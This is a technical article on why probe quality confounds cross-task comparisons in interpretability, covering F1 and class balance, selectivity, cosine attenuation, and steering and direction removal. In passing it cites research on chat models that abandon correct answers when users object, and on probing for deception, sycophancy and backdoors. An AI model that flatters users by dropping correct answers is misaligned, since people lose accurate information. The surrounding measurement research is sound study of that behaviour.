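# Probe quality as a confound when comparing interpretability findings across tasks

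## What a probe score measures and why it differs between tasks

Probing is a method for finding what information a neural network's internal states carry. A researcher runs the network on many inputs, records the numbers it computes partway through, and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict some property of each input from those numbers alone. If the probe does well on inputs left out of its training, the researcher concludes that the network's internal states carry information about the property at that point. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, traces it to studies of word embeddings in 2015. Researchers have since used probes to look for anything from parts of speech to backdoors in large language models.

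In much of this work, researchers fit one probe per property and treat a difference between the probes as a difference inside the model. But they build a new probe for each task from that task's examples and labels, and some probes measure better than others. Probe quality is therefore a confound, meaning that it varies along with the variable under study and could produce the same result by itself.

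A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, each vector has 4,096 entries. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations encode that a sentence is in the past tense. They collect a thousand sentences, label each one "past" or "not past", run the model, and keep the activation h at the last token of each sentence from one chosen layer. A linear probe has a vector of weights w, one for each entry of h, and a threshold term b. It computes w·h + b (multiply each entry by its weight, add everything up, add b) and classifies the sentence as "past" if the result is above zero.

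If activations have only two entries, the weights w are (2, −1), and b = −1, then a sentence with activation (1.5, 0.5) gets 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, so the answer is "past". A sentence with activation (0.5, 1) gets 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so the answer is "not past". Training adjusts w and b to make the answers match the labels as closely as possible.

The vector w is the probe direction. Moving an activation along w changes the probe's answer, but moving it at right angles to w does not. The model may well have its own direction for tense, but w need not be that direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which reviews the idea that models encode concepts as directions, notes that ordinary probing learns w from labelled examples, and that the probe measures the model's own feature when the two directions line up.

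A linear probe with thousands of weights can fit almost any small set of examples. In 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate 4,097 points however they are labeled, even at random, unless the points are specially aligned. *RAPTOR* (2026), a study of linear probes, tested small training sets from six datasets at 28 layers each, and a linear classifier reached zero training error in 152 of the 168 cases. Because success on the training examples shows almost nothing, researchers set some examples aside, and the probe score is the score on those held-out examples.

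The same researcher then fits a second probe to the same model to detect whether a sentence is sarcastic. The tense probe gets an F1 of 0.94 and the sarcasm probe gets 0.70. This gap alone does not show that the model represents sarcasm more faintly than tense, or in a more tangled form.

Belinkov writes the score as a function of the probe, the probing dataset, the model, and the data that the model was trained on. When the same kind of probe is run on the same model for two tasks, only the probing dataset differs. A difference in score may therefore reflect the property the researcher wants to know about, but it may also reflect the number of examples, the accuracy of the labels or the share of positives. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, lists comparing the strength of an encoding across layers as a proper use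 of probing. That comparison can keep the sentences and labels fixed, whereas a comparison across tasks has to change at least the labels and usually changes the sentences as well.

### F1, AUROC and the share of positives

The positives are the sentences labelled "past". Recall is the share of positives that the probe flags. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are positives. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and it is closer to the lower of the two.

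Precision depends on how common the positives are, while recall does not. For example, a probe might correctly flag 90% of positives and wrongly flag 10% of negatives. If 500 of 1,000 sentences are positive, it flags 450 correctly and 50 wrongly, so precision and F1 are both 0.90. If only 100 are positive, it flags 90 correctly and 90 wrongly, so precision falls to 0.50 and F1 to 0.64, even though neither the probe nor the model has changed.

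The baseline F1 score rises with the prevalence p, the share of examples that are positive. A probe that ignores the activations and always answers "positive" has a recall of 1 and a precision of p, so its F1 is 2p/(1+p).

| Share of positives | Precision (90% recall, 10% false positives) | F1 of that probe | F1 of always answering "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
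| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

An F1 of 0.94 can thus be worse than the score from giving every sentence the same label, and an F1 of 0.64 can be respectable. Which class is called positive matters just as much. When a tenth of the sentences are sarcastic, the probe in the table scores 0.64 at finding the sarcastic ones and 0.94 at finding the sincere ones, even though both scores come from the same answers on the same sentences.

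The share of positive examples in each test set could account for the whole F1 gap between the tense and sarcasm probes. A probe with 94% recall and a 6% false-positive rate has an F1 of 0.94 on a balanced test set and 0.70 on one with 7.5% positives. Sarcasm is rare in ordinary text, so a dataset that keeps its natural frequency would have a similarly low share of positives.

The usual remedy is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive than to a randomly chosen negative. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used it to compare probing methods in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* because it does not depend on the choice of threshold. It also does not depend on the share of positives in the test set, since every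 pair contains one example of each class. The share in the training set still matters, because a rare class leaves the probe fewer examples to learn from.

Suppose that both test sets in the running example are half positive and that each probe errs equally often on positives and negatives. Each probe's accuracy then equals its F1, which is 0.94 for the first probe and 0.70 for the sarcasm probe, and prevalence can't explain the gap between them. The sarcasm probe's accuracy is 0.20 above chance, but its F1 is only 0.03 above the score from always answering "positive".

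### Where a low score comes from

A low probe score has four common causes apart from the metric and the class balance. The model may separate the classes only slightly, or it may not encode the label linearly. The other two causes, estimation error and wrong labels, come from the measurement rather than the model.

Class separation is the distance between the mean activations of the positives and the negatives, in units of the spread within a class. If the activations for sarcastic and sincere sentences mostly overlap, even the best possible direction will misclassify many of them, and more data will not help. People usually mean low separation when they say that a model represents something weakly. But separation also depends on the sentences used. A verb-tense dataset full of short, blunt statements may show a wider separation than one drawn from novels.

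A model can also encode a label in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Suppose it encodes the tone of a sentence's words along one direction and the tone of the situation they describe along another, and a sentence is sarcastic when the two disagree, as in praise for a cancelled train. A linear probe can easily read each tone, but no single flat boundary separates the sentences where the tones agree from those where they disagree. A probe with a nonlinear layer could separate them. Good performance by the network does not rule out such a case. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), which tracks linear probes during training, notes that a network can have high training accuracy while its final-layer representation has poor linear structure. Such cases are why Barez and colleagues warn against concluding from low probe accuracy that a property is not encoded.

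A probe's score also depends on where the researcher takes the activations. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, trained linear probes to predict how often a given letter occurs in a word. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy was above 90% at individual tokens in the early layers, above 80% at the word's last token, and below 80% at the last token of the prompt. If a researcher probed one property at the word and another at the end of the prompt, the difference in scores could be due to the positions as well as the properties.

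Estimation error is the gap between the fitted direction and the one that unlimited clean data would give. A few hundred sentences are too few to determine 4,096 weights precisely, so part of w reflects chance features of the sample, which lowers accuracy on held-out sentences. Kantamneni and colleagues deliberately varied the conditions that affect this error across 113 classification datasets. They changed the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024, the share of positives from 5% to 95%, and the share of randomly flipped labels from zero to half, all without changing the model. If the researcher had 5,000 sentences for tense and 300 for sarcasm, some of the gap between 0.94 and 0.70 is probably estimation error.

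Wrong labels in the training set distort the direction the probe learns. Wrong labels in the test set count correct answers as errors, which lowers the score of even a perfect probe. If a probe is right with probability a on a balanced test set, and a share e of the test labels is wrong at random, the measured accuracy is a(1−e) + (1−a)e. A sarcasm probe as good as the tense probe (a = 0.94) would therefore score 0.70 if 27% of the sarcasm test labels were wrong. That error rate is high, but annotators disagree about sarcasm, whereas a parser can label tense fairly mechanically. With 10% wrong labels, the same probe would score 0.85.

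One partial safeguard against this is to compare the probe's score with what Belinkov calls a skyline, an estimate of the best score achievable on the task, such as human performance or the score of a model trained directly on the text. If a second group of annotators agrees with the sarcasm labels only 75% of the time, a probe that scores 0.70 is close to the estimated maximum.

High scores can also mislead, because a probe will use any pattern that predicts the label, even if that pattern is not the property being studied. If the past-tense sentences in a dataset come from novels and the others from instruction manuals, a probe can score well on tense by detecting genre. *Probing the Probes* (2025), a study of how well probes match the concepts they are meant to capture, concludes that probes often reach high accuracy by relying heavily on spurious correlations, and that accuracy is an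 unreliable guide to whether a probe has found its concept. Such correlations can come from a task's format as well as its subject matter. A difference in scores between two tasks may therefore mean only that one dataset contained an easy shortcut.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Some labels can usually be predicted from the word alone. "Dog" is nearly always a noun, so a probe that can recognise words and memorise a tag for each will do well at part-of-speech tagging even if the model doesn't represent nouns as a category. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) compared BERT, a language model that takes the whole sentence into account, with a bare code for the identity of each word. On simple tagging tasks, when they allowed only simple probes, the word codes almost always appeared to contain more linguistic structure than BERT. They called the result nonsensical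 and blamed the tasks, in which word identity is the most important factor.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this kind of memorisation. They worked with ELMo, a language model from 2018, and a part-of-speech task with 45 tags. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it for every occurrence of that word, so "dog" might always be labelled a preposition. No model can have learned these random tags in advance, so the probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Their measure, selectivity, is accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on the control task.

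A linear probe on ELMo's first layer scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Adding the hidden layer improved accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points but made the probe much better at memorising the random ones.

They also found that selectivity can reverse a comparison. Linear probes scored higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, which suggests that the first layer represents parts of speech better. But selectivity was higher on the second layer, 31.4 against 26.0. The first layer is closer to the input words, so a probe may be able to identify individual words more easily there. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, an essay that accompanied the paper, says the result fits this explanation but doesn't confirm it, and "merely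 reopens the question" of which layer is better.

The ranking of two layers can flip even when the sentences and the real labels are identical, so rankings of tasks are even less reliable. *CHRONOLENS* (Bhatia, Schlenker and colleagues, 2026), a study of how parliamentary language changed between 1803 and 2026, fitted linear probes for several properties in five languages. It warns that raw accuracy is not comparable across these tasks because they differ in their number of classes and in how evenly the labels are distributed.

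| Task (English) | Classes | Share of largest class | Accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech act | 3 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| Tense | 3 | 0.51 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| Subordination | 2 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.19 |
| Policy topic | 13 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The task with the lowest accuracy has the highest selectivity. Across languages, the speech-act probes reach accuracies of 0.95 to 0.97, but the largest class makes up 0.84 to 0.96 of the held-out examples, and selectivity is only 0.05 to 0.21. Bhatia and colleagues therefore treat findings based on the low-selectivity tasks with extra caution. They add that these diagnostics do not test whether the labels, which they derived automatically from parses and word lists, are correct.

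Ranking the tasks by selectivity would also be a mistake. On English speech acts, always answering with the largest class is right 84% of the time, and the probe gains 13 of the remaining 16 points, or about four fifths. On policy topic, it gains 67 of the 92 points above the same kind of baseline, a little under three quarters, so speech acts rank higher by this measure. The low selectivity on speech acts shows that an accuracy of 0.97 is weak evidence by itself, but not that the model encodes speech acts poorly.

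Papers also use the word "control" for different procedures. Bhatia and colleagues permuted the labels across examples, so no rule learned in training carries over to the held-out set, and control accuracy mainly reflects class balance. Hewitt and Liang assigned each word a random label, and words recur between the training and held-out sets, so their control accuracy reflects memorisation. Pimentel and colleagues also shuffled labels, but measured accuracy on the training set to gauge the probe's complexity. Selectivity figures are therefore not directly comparable between papers that built their controls differently.

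Some labels have no suitable control. Belinkov observes that control tasks of the 2019 kind fit properties of words, and that it is less clear how to apply them to properties of whole sentences. Sarcasm is a property of whole sentences, and each sentence in the dataset occurs only once. Learning the random labels of the training sentences therefore doesn't help a probe predict those of held-out sentences, and control accuracy stays at chance, which is 0.50. Selectivity is then accuracy minus 0.50, and subtracting the same 0.50 from the tense probe's accuracy doesn't change the gap between the two tasks.

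Datta and colleagues rejected control tasks for their letter-counting probes for a related reason. They split the data so that no word in the training set appears in the test set, so memorising the counts for training words doesn't help a probe on the test. This deals with memorisation more directly than a control task would, but a probe could still use other shortcuts. Longer words contain more of most letters, so a probe that detected only a word's length would still beat chance at counting its e's.

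## How a weaker probe makes the same structure look different

Many interpretability findings depend on the probe's direction as well as its score. A researcher might measure how closely the tense and sarcasm directions align with each other or with a third direction, usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. A fitted direction contains both signal and noise, and because the noise does not tend to align with any other direction, it pulls the cosine towards zero. A noisier probe therefore makes its task look less similar to whatever the researcher compares it with.

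### Two Gaussian classes

Suppose activations have d entries, and the positives and negatives each follow a Gaussian around their own mean, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The class separation r is then the distance between the two means. The researcher has n examples of each class and fits the simplest linear probe, the difference-of-means probe. Its direction is the average of the positives minus the average of the negatives, and its threshold is halfway between the two averages. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), which traces how a model computes the directions that probes find, fits all its probes this way.

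The true direction is the difference between the two real means, a vector of length r. An average of n examples has an error with variance 1/n in each entry. The fitted direction is the difference between two such averages, and their variances add, so its error has variance 2/n in each entry. Over d entries the squared errors add up to about 2d/n, so the error vector has length about √(2d/n).

In high dimensions this error vector lies almost exactly at right angles to the true direction, because only about one part in d of its squared length falls along any single line. The fitted direction is then the long side of a right triangle whose two shorter sides are the signal, of length r, and the error, of length √(2d/n). The cosine between the fitted and the true direction, written c here, is the signal side divided by the long side:

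c ≈ r / √(r² + 2d/n) = 1 / √(1 + 2/k), where k = n r² / d.

So k alone determines the quality of the direction. Doubling the separation improves the direction as much as collecting four times as many examples, and doubling the dimension halves k.

Accuracy follows from c. The probe projects each new activation onto the fitted direction. Because that direction is tilted away from the true one, the class means are only r × c apart along it, while the spread within each class is still 1. Each mean therefore lies rc/2 from the threshold, and

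accuracy ≈ Φ(rc/2),

where Φ(x), the normal distribution function, is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

*Asymptotic Properties of the Misclassification Errors for Euclidean Distance Discriminant Rule* (Watanabe, Hyodo and colleagues, 2014) proves a more general version of the accuracy formula for the case where d and n grow together. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) uses the same two-Gaussian setup to study compressed language models. Varshney's formula for the cosine between two fitted directions was off by at most 0.0015 in eleven simulated settings.

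The derivation ignores both threshold error and correlations between dimensions. With classes of equal size, the threshold error is small, because the midpoint between the averages is off by about 1/√(2n) along the probe direction, or 0.05 for n = 200. The correlations matter much more for real activations.

### Tasks A and B

Let d = 1,000 and n = 200 for both tasks, with a separation of 4 for task A and 2 for task B. These values reproduce the tense and sarcasm probes' scores of 0.94 and 0.70, so task A can stand for tense and task B for sarcasm.

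| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Class separation r | 4 | 2 |
| Length of the error vector | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| k | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Cosine of fitted with true direction | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Angle between them | 38° | 58° |
| F1 of the fitted probe | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| F1 if the true direction were known | 0.98 | 0.84 |

Both error vectors have the same length because the two tasks share d and n. An error of this length lowers F1 more on task B because task B's signal is shorter. Even with perfect directions, the F1 scores would differ by 0.14, and estimation error accounts for the other 0.10 of the gap.

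Now suppose the researcher measures how closely each task's direction aligns with a reference direction that is known exactly, such as the vector that the model's output layer uses to score a particular token. The researcher can read this vector from the weights without fitting anything. Let the true cosine with the reference be 0.6 for both tasks. Only the signal part of each fitted direction carries that alignment, so the measured cosine is 0.6 × c, which is 0.6 × 0.78 = 0.47 for task A and 0.6 × 0.53 = 0.32 for task B. The researcher would conclude that task A's direction aligns with the reference about 1.5 times as strongly as task B's, although the true alignments are equal.

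Repeating the experiment would not expose the mistake. If the researcher refitted both probes on new sentences, each measured cosine would typically move by only about 0.02, so the difference of 0.15 would appear every time and pass a significance test. Averaging the cosines from many refits would not help either, because each one is too low by about the same factor. Pooling all the sentences into one larger training set would help, because it raises k. Weakening probe A by fitting it on 50 examples per class would also remove the gap, because both probes would then have the same k.

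The researcher could not have told from the F1 scores alone how large the distortion was, because overlapping classes and estimation error both lower F1, but only estimation error shrinks the cosine. With an enormous training set, a task with a separation of only 1.07 would also give an F1 of 0.70, but its fitted direction would be almost perfect and its measured cosine would be the true 0.6.

The size of the effect also depends on the task's value of k. In 4,096 dimensions, with the same separations and training sets, the two cosines with the truth would fall to 0.53 and 0.30. At the other extreme, Varshney measured separations of 33 to 61 between harmful and harmless prompts in a small Qwen model. At those separations, a probe trained on 256 examples per class has almost no attenuation.

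### When both directions are estimated

More often the researcher has no exact reference and compares one fitted direction with another. Each is then a mixture of its true direction, weighted by its own c, and noise. If the two sets of noise are independent, they are nearly at right angles to each other and to both signals, so only the product of the signal parts survives:

measured cosine ≈ true cosine × c₁ × c₂.

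If the true directions for tasks A and B have a cosine of 0.6, the researcher will measure 0.6 × 0.78 × 0.53 = 0.25. Two probes for task B, fitted on separate sets of sentences, would have a cosine of only 0.29 with each other, even though both estimate the same true direction. A low cosine between probes is therefore weak evidence that the underlying directions differ. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares five kinds of probe for each of three behaviours, including deception and sycophancy, interprets cosines well below 1 as "genuinely different directions". That interpretation requires an estimate of how noisy each direction is.

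This rule dates to 1904, when the psychologist Charles Spearman showed that random measurement error shrinks the correlation between two quantities. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* (Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde, 2020) gives the modern form, in which the measured correlation is the true correlation divided by √((1 + a)(1 + b)), where a and b are the ratios of error variance to true variance in the two measurements. For a difference-of-means probe, this ratio is the squared length of the error over the squared length of the signal, (2d/n)/r², which equals 2/k. Substituting each probe's 2/k for a and b gives the product of cosines above.

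Brain imaging researchers faced this problem before interpretability researchers did. They correlate the patterns of activity that different stimuli evoke to test whether one brain region represents two stimuli more similarly than another region does. In *Comparing the similarity and spatial structure of neural representations*, Diedrichsen, Ridgway and colleagues (2011) called comparing raw correlations between regions statistically invalid, partly because some regions are noisier than others. They simulated three stimuli with five trials each and varied the noise. By their formula, a true correlation of 0.8 appears as 0.73 at the lowest noise level they used and 0.27 at the highest. They concluded that the rank order of correlations within a region is still interpretable but their sizes are not. With probes, even the rank order can change, because each task has its own separation and so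 its own noise ratio.

The same mechanism can also hide or exaggerate a real difference. The table shows tasks A and B again, each measured against the exact reference, for four sets of true values.

| True cosine, A | True cosine, B | Measured, A | Measured, B | What the researcher sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.32 | A difference that does not exist |
| 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.32 | No difference |
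| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.32 | The difference reversed |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.21 | A real difference, exaggerated |

A finding that two tasks look alike is thus no more reliable than a finding that they differ. But independent noise doesn't make unrelated directions look similar. If the true cosine is zero, the measured cosine is also zero on average, and a positive cosine doesn't become negative, apart from chance fluctuations of about 0.03 in 1,000 dimensions.

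### Correlated dimensions and unequal classes

Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), a study of how truthfulness probes carry over between kinds of falsehood, reports fewer than 100 effective dimensions in activations with 8,192 entries. Two quantities are then needed in place of the single number d. For a difference-of-means probe, the plain cosine depends on the total variance over all dimensions. Accuracy depends, by the formula of Watanabe and colleagues, on the sum of the squared variances, which a few high-variance directions can dominate. Suppose the total variance in task B stays at 1,000 but sits in 100 directions with a variance of 10 each. The fitted direction still has a cosine of about 0.53 with the true direction, but accuracy falls from 0.70 to below 0.60.

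Accuracy does track a cosine weighted by the covariance of the activations, which gives more weight to directions in which the data vary a lot. In *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) trained logistic probes on 24 datasets, tested each probe on other datasets of the same kind, and compared its AUROC there with its cosine to a probe trained on the test task. A linear fit on the weighted cosine explained at least 93% of the variance in AUROC in every condition, while a fit on the plain cosine explained as little as 6%. A high score on a task is therefore weak evidence that the probe is close, in plain cosine, to that task's own direction.

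This matters when researchers score one direction and analyse another. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* reports accuracy for a direction corrected for covariance but traces the raw difference of means through the model, so the accuracy does not describe the direction it analyses.

Differences in class size or spread mostly affect the threshold. Watanabe and colleagues show that the midpoint rule favours the class with more training examples, by an amount that grows with the dimension. If task B had 300 positives and 100 negatives, the rule would classify about 90% of new positives correctly but only 37% of new negatives, because the threshold would lie on the wrong side of the negatives' mean. Unequal spread has a similar effect, which *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, a brain-imaging study, includes in its formula for classifiers trained on few examples.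 Moving the threshold corrects the F1 without changing the direction. Unequal variances matter less for the cosine, because when the classes are the same size, the error length depends only on the average of their total variances.

The accuracy formula needs only the projections onto the probe direction to be roughly Gaussian, and Ying and colleagues found that most of theirs were. The formula can fail when activations have heavy tails, meaning frequent extreme values. *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions* (Adomaityte, Sicuro and Vivo, 2023) showed that two datasets with the same means and variances can give different accuracies when one has heavy tails, so no formula built from r, n and d alone can cover both.

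### Logistic regression and regularisation

Most probes are logistic regressions, which choose the weights that make the training labels most probable. As *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models* (2020) explains, such weights exist only if no flat boundary separates the two classes. With 400 examples in 1,000 dimensions, as in the running example, the classes are practically always separable, so the weights can grow forever, each increase making the labels slightly more probable. Researchers therefore add a ridge penalty, a term proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which guarantees a unique solution.

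*High Dimensional Classification via Regularized and Unregularized Empirical Risk Minimization* (Mai and Liao, 2019) derives the direction of such a penalised probe for two Gaussian classes. The direction is again a signal plus Gaussian noise, so attenuation works in the same way. When the spread is equal in all directions, the ratio of noise to signal is smallest under a very strong penalty, and the probe's cosine with the true direction then equals that of the difference of means, 1/√(1 + 2/k). A logistic probe with a weaker penalty does worse, so 0.78 and 0.53 are the best values that a ridge-penalised probe could reach on data of this kind.

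When dimensions are correlated, the penalty also changes which direction the probe estimates. With unlimited data and no penalty, logistic regression converges to the difference of means corrected for covariance, which gives less weight to noisy dimensions. As the penalty grows, the probe's direction moves towards the raw difference of means. If a researcher tunes the penalty separately for each of two tasks, the probes may estimate different kinds of direction, and the cosine between them will depend on the penalties as well as the model.

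Too little regularisation can produce a better score with a worse direction. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, predicted people's birth years from the activations of Llama-2-7B. Ordinary regression gives each principal direction of the activations a weight equal to its covariance with the target divided by its variance. In any sample, a direction unrelated to birth year still has a small covariance with it by chance, and dividing by a tiny variance can turn this into a large weight. A ridge penalty adds a constant to the variance before the division, which limits the weight.

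On the data used for fitting, the unpenalised probe had an error of 0.067 and the best ridge probe 0.251. Emneby and colleagues also searched directly for the direction that changes the model's predicted decade when the value along it is swapped between two people. The unpenalised probe was 84.7° from that direction, almost a right angle, and the ridge probe 26.3°. The problem showed up on held-out data, where the unpenalised probe's error rose to 0.38 while the ridge probe's was 0.28. In a small transformer trained on a synthetic task, however, the unpenalised probe had the lower error even on held-out data, yet changing activations along its direction still had almost no effect on the output. These results are for numerical targets and may not carry over to classification, but they show that the better-scoring probe does not always have the more trustworthy direction.

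### From a direction to a subspace

Some analyses replace the single direction with a subspace, a set of several directions that together carry a property. Estimation error tilts subspaces too, and the ratio that governs the tilt is again noise over signal. Huang (2025), in *Spectral Identifiability for Interpretable Probe Geometry*, considers the subspace in which activations are largest on average, which is the span of the leading eigenvectors of their second-moment matrix. The signal is the eigengap, the drop between the last eigenvalue inside the subspace and the first one outside it. The noise Δ is the size of the error in the matrix as estimated from the sample. Then

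sine of the angle between true and estimated subspace ≤ Δ / eigengap,

and Δ shrinks roughly as 1/√n. Huang also bounds how often the tilt changes the probe's answers, and proposes that researchers treat a probe as stable when Δ is smaller than the eigengap. In tests on synthetic data, every measured angle respected the bound.

The two-Gaussian model shows that this criterion is conservative. With the origin halfway between the class means, the eigengap is r²/4, which is 4 for task A and 1 for task B. With 400 examples in 1,000 dimensions, Δ is above 5 for both tasks, so neither meets it. Yet the difference-of-means direction for task A has a cosine of 0.78 with the true direction. It does better than the bound suggests because it uses the labels, whereas Huang's subspace depends only on the activations. Huang describes the condition as sufficient but not necessary, so failing it is a reason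 to check a probe but doesn't prove that its direction is bad.

### Shared examples and systematic errors

The product rule assumes that the two probes have independent noise. Researchers often break this assumption by using one set of neutral sentences as the negatives for several tasks. Any chance error in the average of those sentences shifts every probe direction the same way. If tasks A and B shared their 200 negatives and the true directions were at right angles, the measured cosine would be about 0.26 instead of 0. With a true cosine of 0.6, it would be 0.51, twice the value for separate negatives. Diedrichsen and colleagues found the same artefact in simulated brain-imaging data, where subtracting one noisy control pattern from every other pattern added an artificial positive correlation that grew with the noise.

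Mai and Liao show that different kinds of probe fitted to the same sentences have correlated noise, so a high cosine similarity between a logistic and a least-squares probe may partly reflect the sample they share.

Random label errors can be modeled as a smaller separation between the classes, because flipping a share e of the labels in each class multiplies the difference between the class averages by 1 − 2e. With 10% of the labels wrong, probe B's cosine with the true direction drops from 0.53 to about 0.45, and more data can make up for the drop. But if annotators consistently miss deadpan sarcasm, the class averages shift in a particular direction, and more data won't correct the shift.

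A shortcut in the data has the same effect. Suppose both datasets have the same genre shortcut, which adds a genre component of length 2 to each difference of means. If the true directions for A and B are at right angles to each other and to genre, the cosine between the probes will still be 0.32, however many sentences the researcher collects.

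## Which interpretability findings are exposed, and in which direction they err

Probe quality affects cosines, and it also affects the results when researchers push activations along a probe direction, delete that direction, count the directions that carry a concept, plot probe scores by layer, or use probes to label text for further analysis. A weaker probe usually makes an effect look smaller, but it can also make one appear where there is none. Some measures rise as the probe gets worse, including one in the Pythia case described later.

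### Steering and direction removal

Researchers test whether a model uses a concept by changing its activations and observing the effect on its behaviour. Steering adds a multiple of the probe direction to each activation. Direction removal subtracts each activation's component along that direction, so the original probe can no longer tell the classes apart. If removing the tense direction changes the model's output more than removing the sarcasm direction, researchers may conclude that the model relies more on tense.

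Both interventions act along the fitted direction, but in the simplest case the model uses the true one. If the cosine between the two directions is c, a push of length s along the fitted direction moves the activation by s × c along the true direction. In the running example, that is 78% of the push for task A and 53% for task B.

Removal is affected more because the cosine enters twice. The class difference has length r along the true direction, and its component along the fitted direction has length r × c. Subtracting that component shortens the difference along the true direction by r × c × c. Removal therefore removes a fraction c² of the class difference, about 62% for task A and 29% for task B. Even if the model relies equally on both concepts, removal will look about twice as effective for task A.

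Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, tested how much the thoroughness of an intervention matters. They edited BERT's activations while it chose between singular and plural verbs, then used separately trained probes to check how completely each edit changed the target property and how little it changed another property. Methods that did well on both counts also changed BERT's behaviour more. Methods that delete a property did far worse than methods that switch it to the opposite value.

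Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) provide a more direct test in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*. They studied whether a chat model that answers a trivia question correctly holds its answer or flips to a wrong one when the user objects. For questions that had produced both outcomes, they took the mean difference between the activations before a flip and before a hold. They scored this direction on held-out questions, having decided in advance to call it usable if its AUROC reached 0.70 and beat a threshold from shuffled labels. Only the three largest of the eight models passed. Aamir and Bin Adil then removed the direction at every layer in two of those three and in one model that had failed.

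| Model | AUROC | Flip rate before removal | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

They conclude that probe quality predicts whether removal will have an effect. Attenuation would produce this pattern, but the evidence for the pattern is thin. The comparison covers only three models, which differ in size and training as well as in their probes. The estimated reduction also does not grow steadily with AUROC, since it is larger for the worst probe than for the middle one. The interval for Qwen2.5-1.5B includes −4.8, so the results do not show that removal did less there than in Qwen2.5-7B. The clearest contrast is between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, whose effects differ by 6.2 points, or about two and a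 half standard errors judging by the intervals.

Estimation error may explain part of a low AUROC. Aamir and Bin Adil suggest this for Qwen2.5-14B, which scored 0.720 and flipped so rarely that they had only 123 flips from 61 questions to fit on. They did not run the removal test on that model, to stay within budget. But sample size does not explain the null result in Llama-3.1-8B, because its direction came from 84 questions, more than the 75 for Qwen2.5-7B.

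The same study contains a likely case of attenuated cosines. Aamir and Bin Adil also fitted a separate direction for each of four kinds of objection: simple doubt, an appeal to an expert, an appeal to other people's opinions, and emotional distress. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosines between these directions ranged from 0.10 to 0.50, and the two lowest both involved distress. The model had given in to distress only 11 times, and a direction fitted on 11 positives would have low cosines with the others even if the mechanism were the same. The low cosines therefore don't show that the model gives in to distress by a different mechanism, though it may.

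A higher probe score does not always come with a larger steering effect. In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) trained probes for a speaker's sex, age and accent at every layer of three speech recognisers. They then steered the activations of speakers with high error rates towards those of speakers with lower ones. Across layers, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the benefit of steering was 0.004 for sex in Whisper and 0.643 for age in HuBERT. These correlations compare layers within one task, so they do not directly test comparisons between tasks.

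The missing correlation in Whisper is compatible with attenuation. Bourrel and colleagues used about 100,000 training clips per task, and the activations have only 1,024 entries. With so much data, the error in the estimated directions should be small at every layer, so differences in accuracy would come mainly from class separation.

They also found that probes are a poor way to measure the effect of steering based on them. In one run on a third recogniser, Wav2Vec2, steering raised the share of male speakers whom the next layer's probe labelled female from 8% to 99.9%, but the recogniser's word error rate on those speakers rose by 0.12 points instead of falling.

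Within a single task, the direction with the better probe score can steer worse. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared directions ranging from the raw difference of means to a version corrected for covariance, in three language models. The best-scoring directions had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while the raw difference of means scored 0.60 to 0.89. To compare steering fairly, they set the steering strength so that each direction disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. On truthfulness, the best-scoring direction then had only 21% to 64% of the effect of the raw difference of means.

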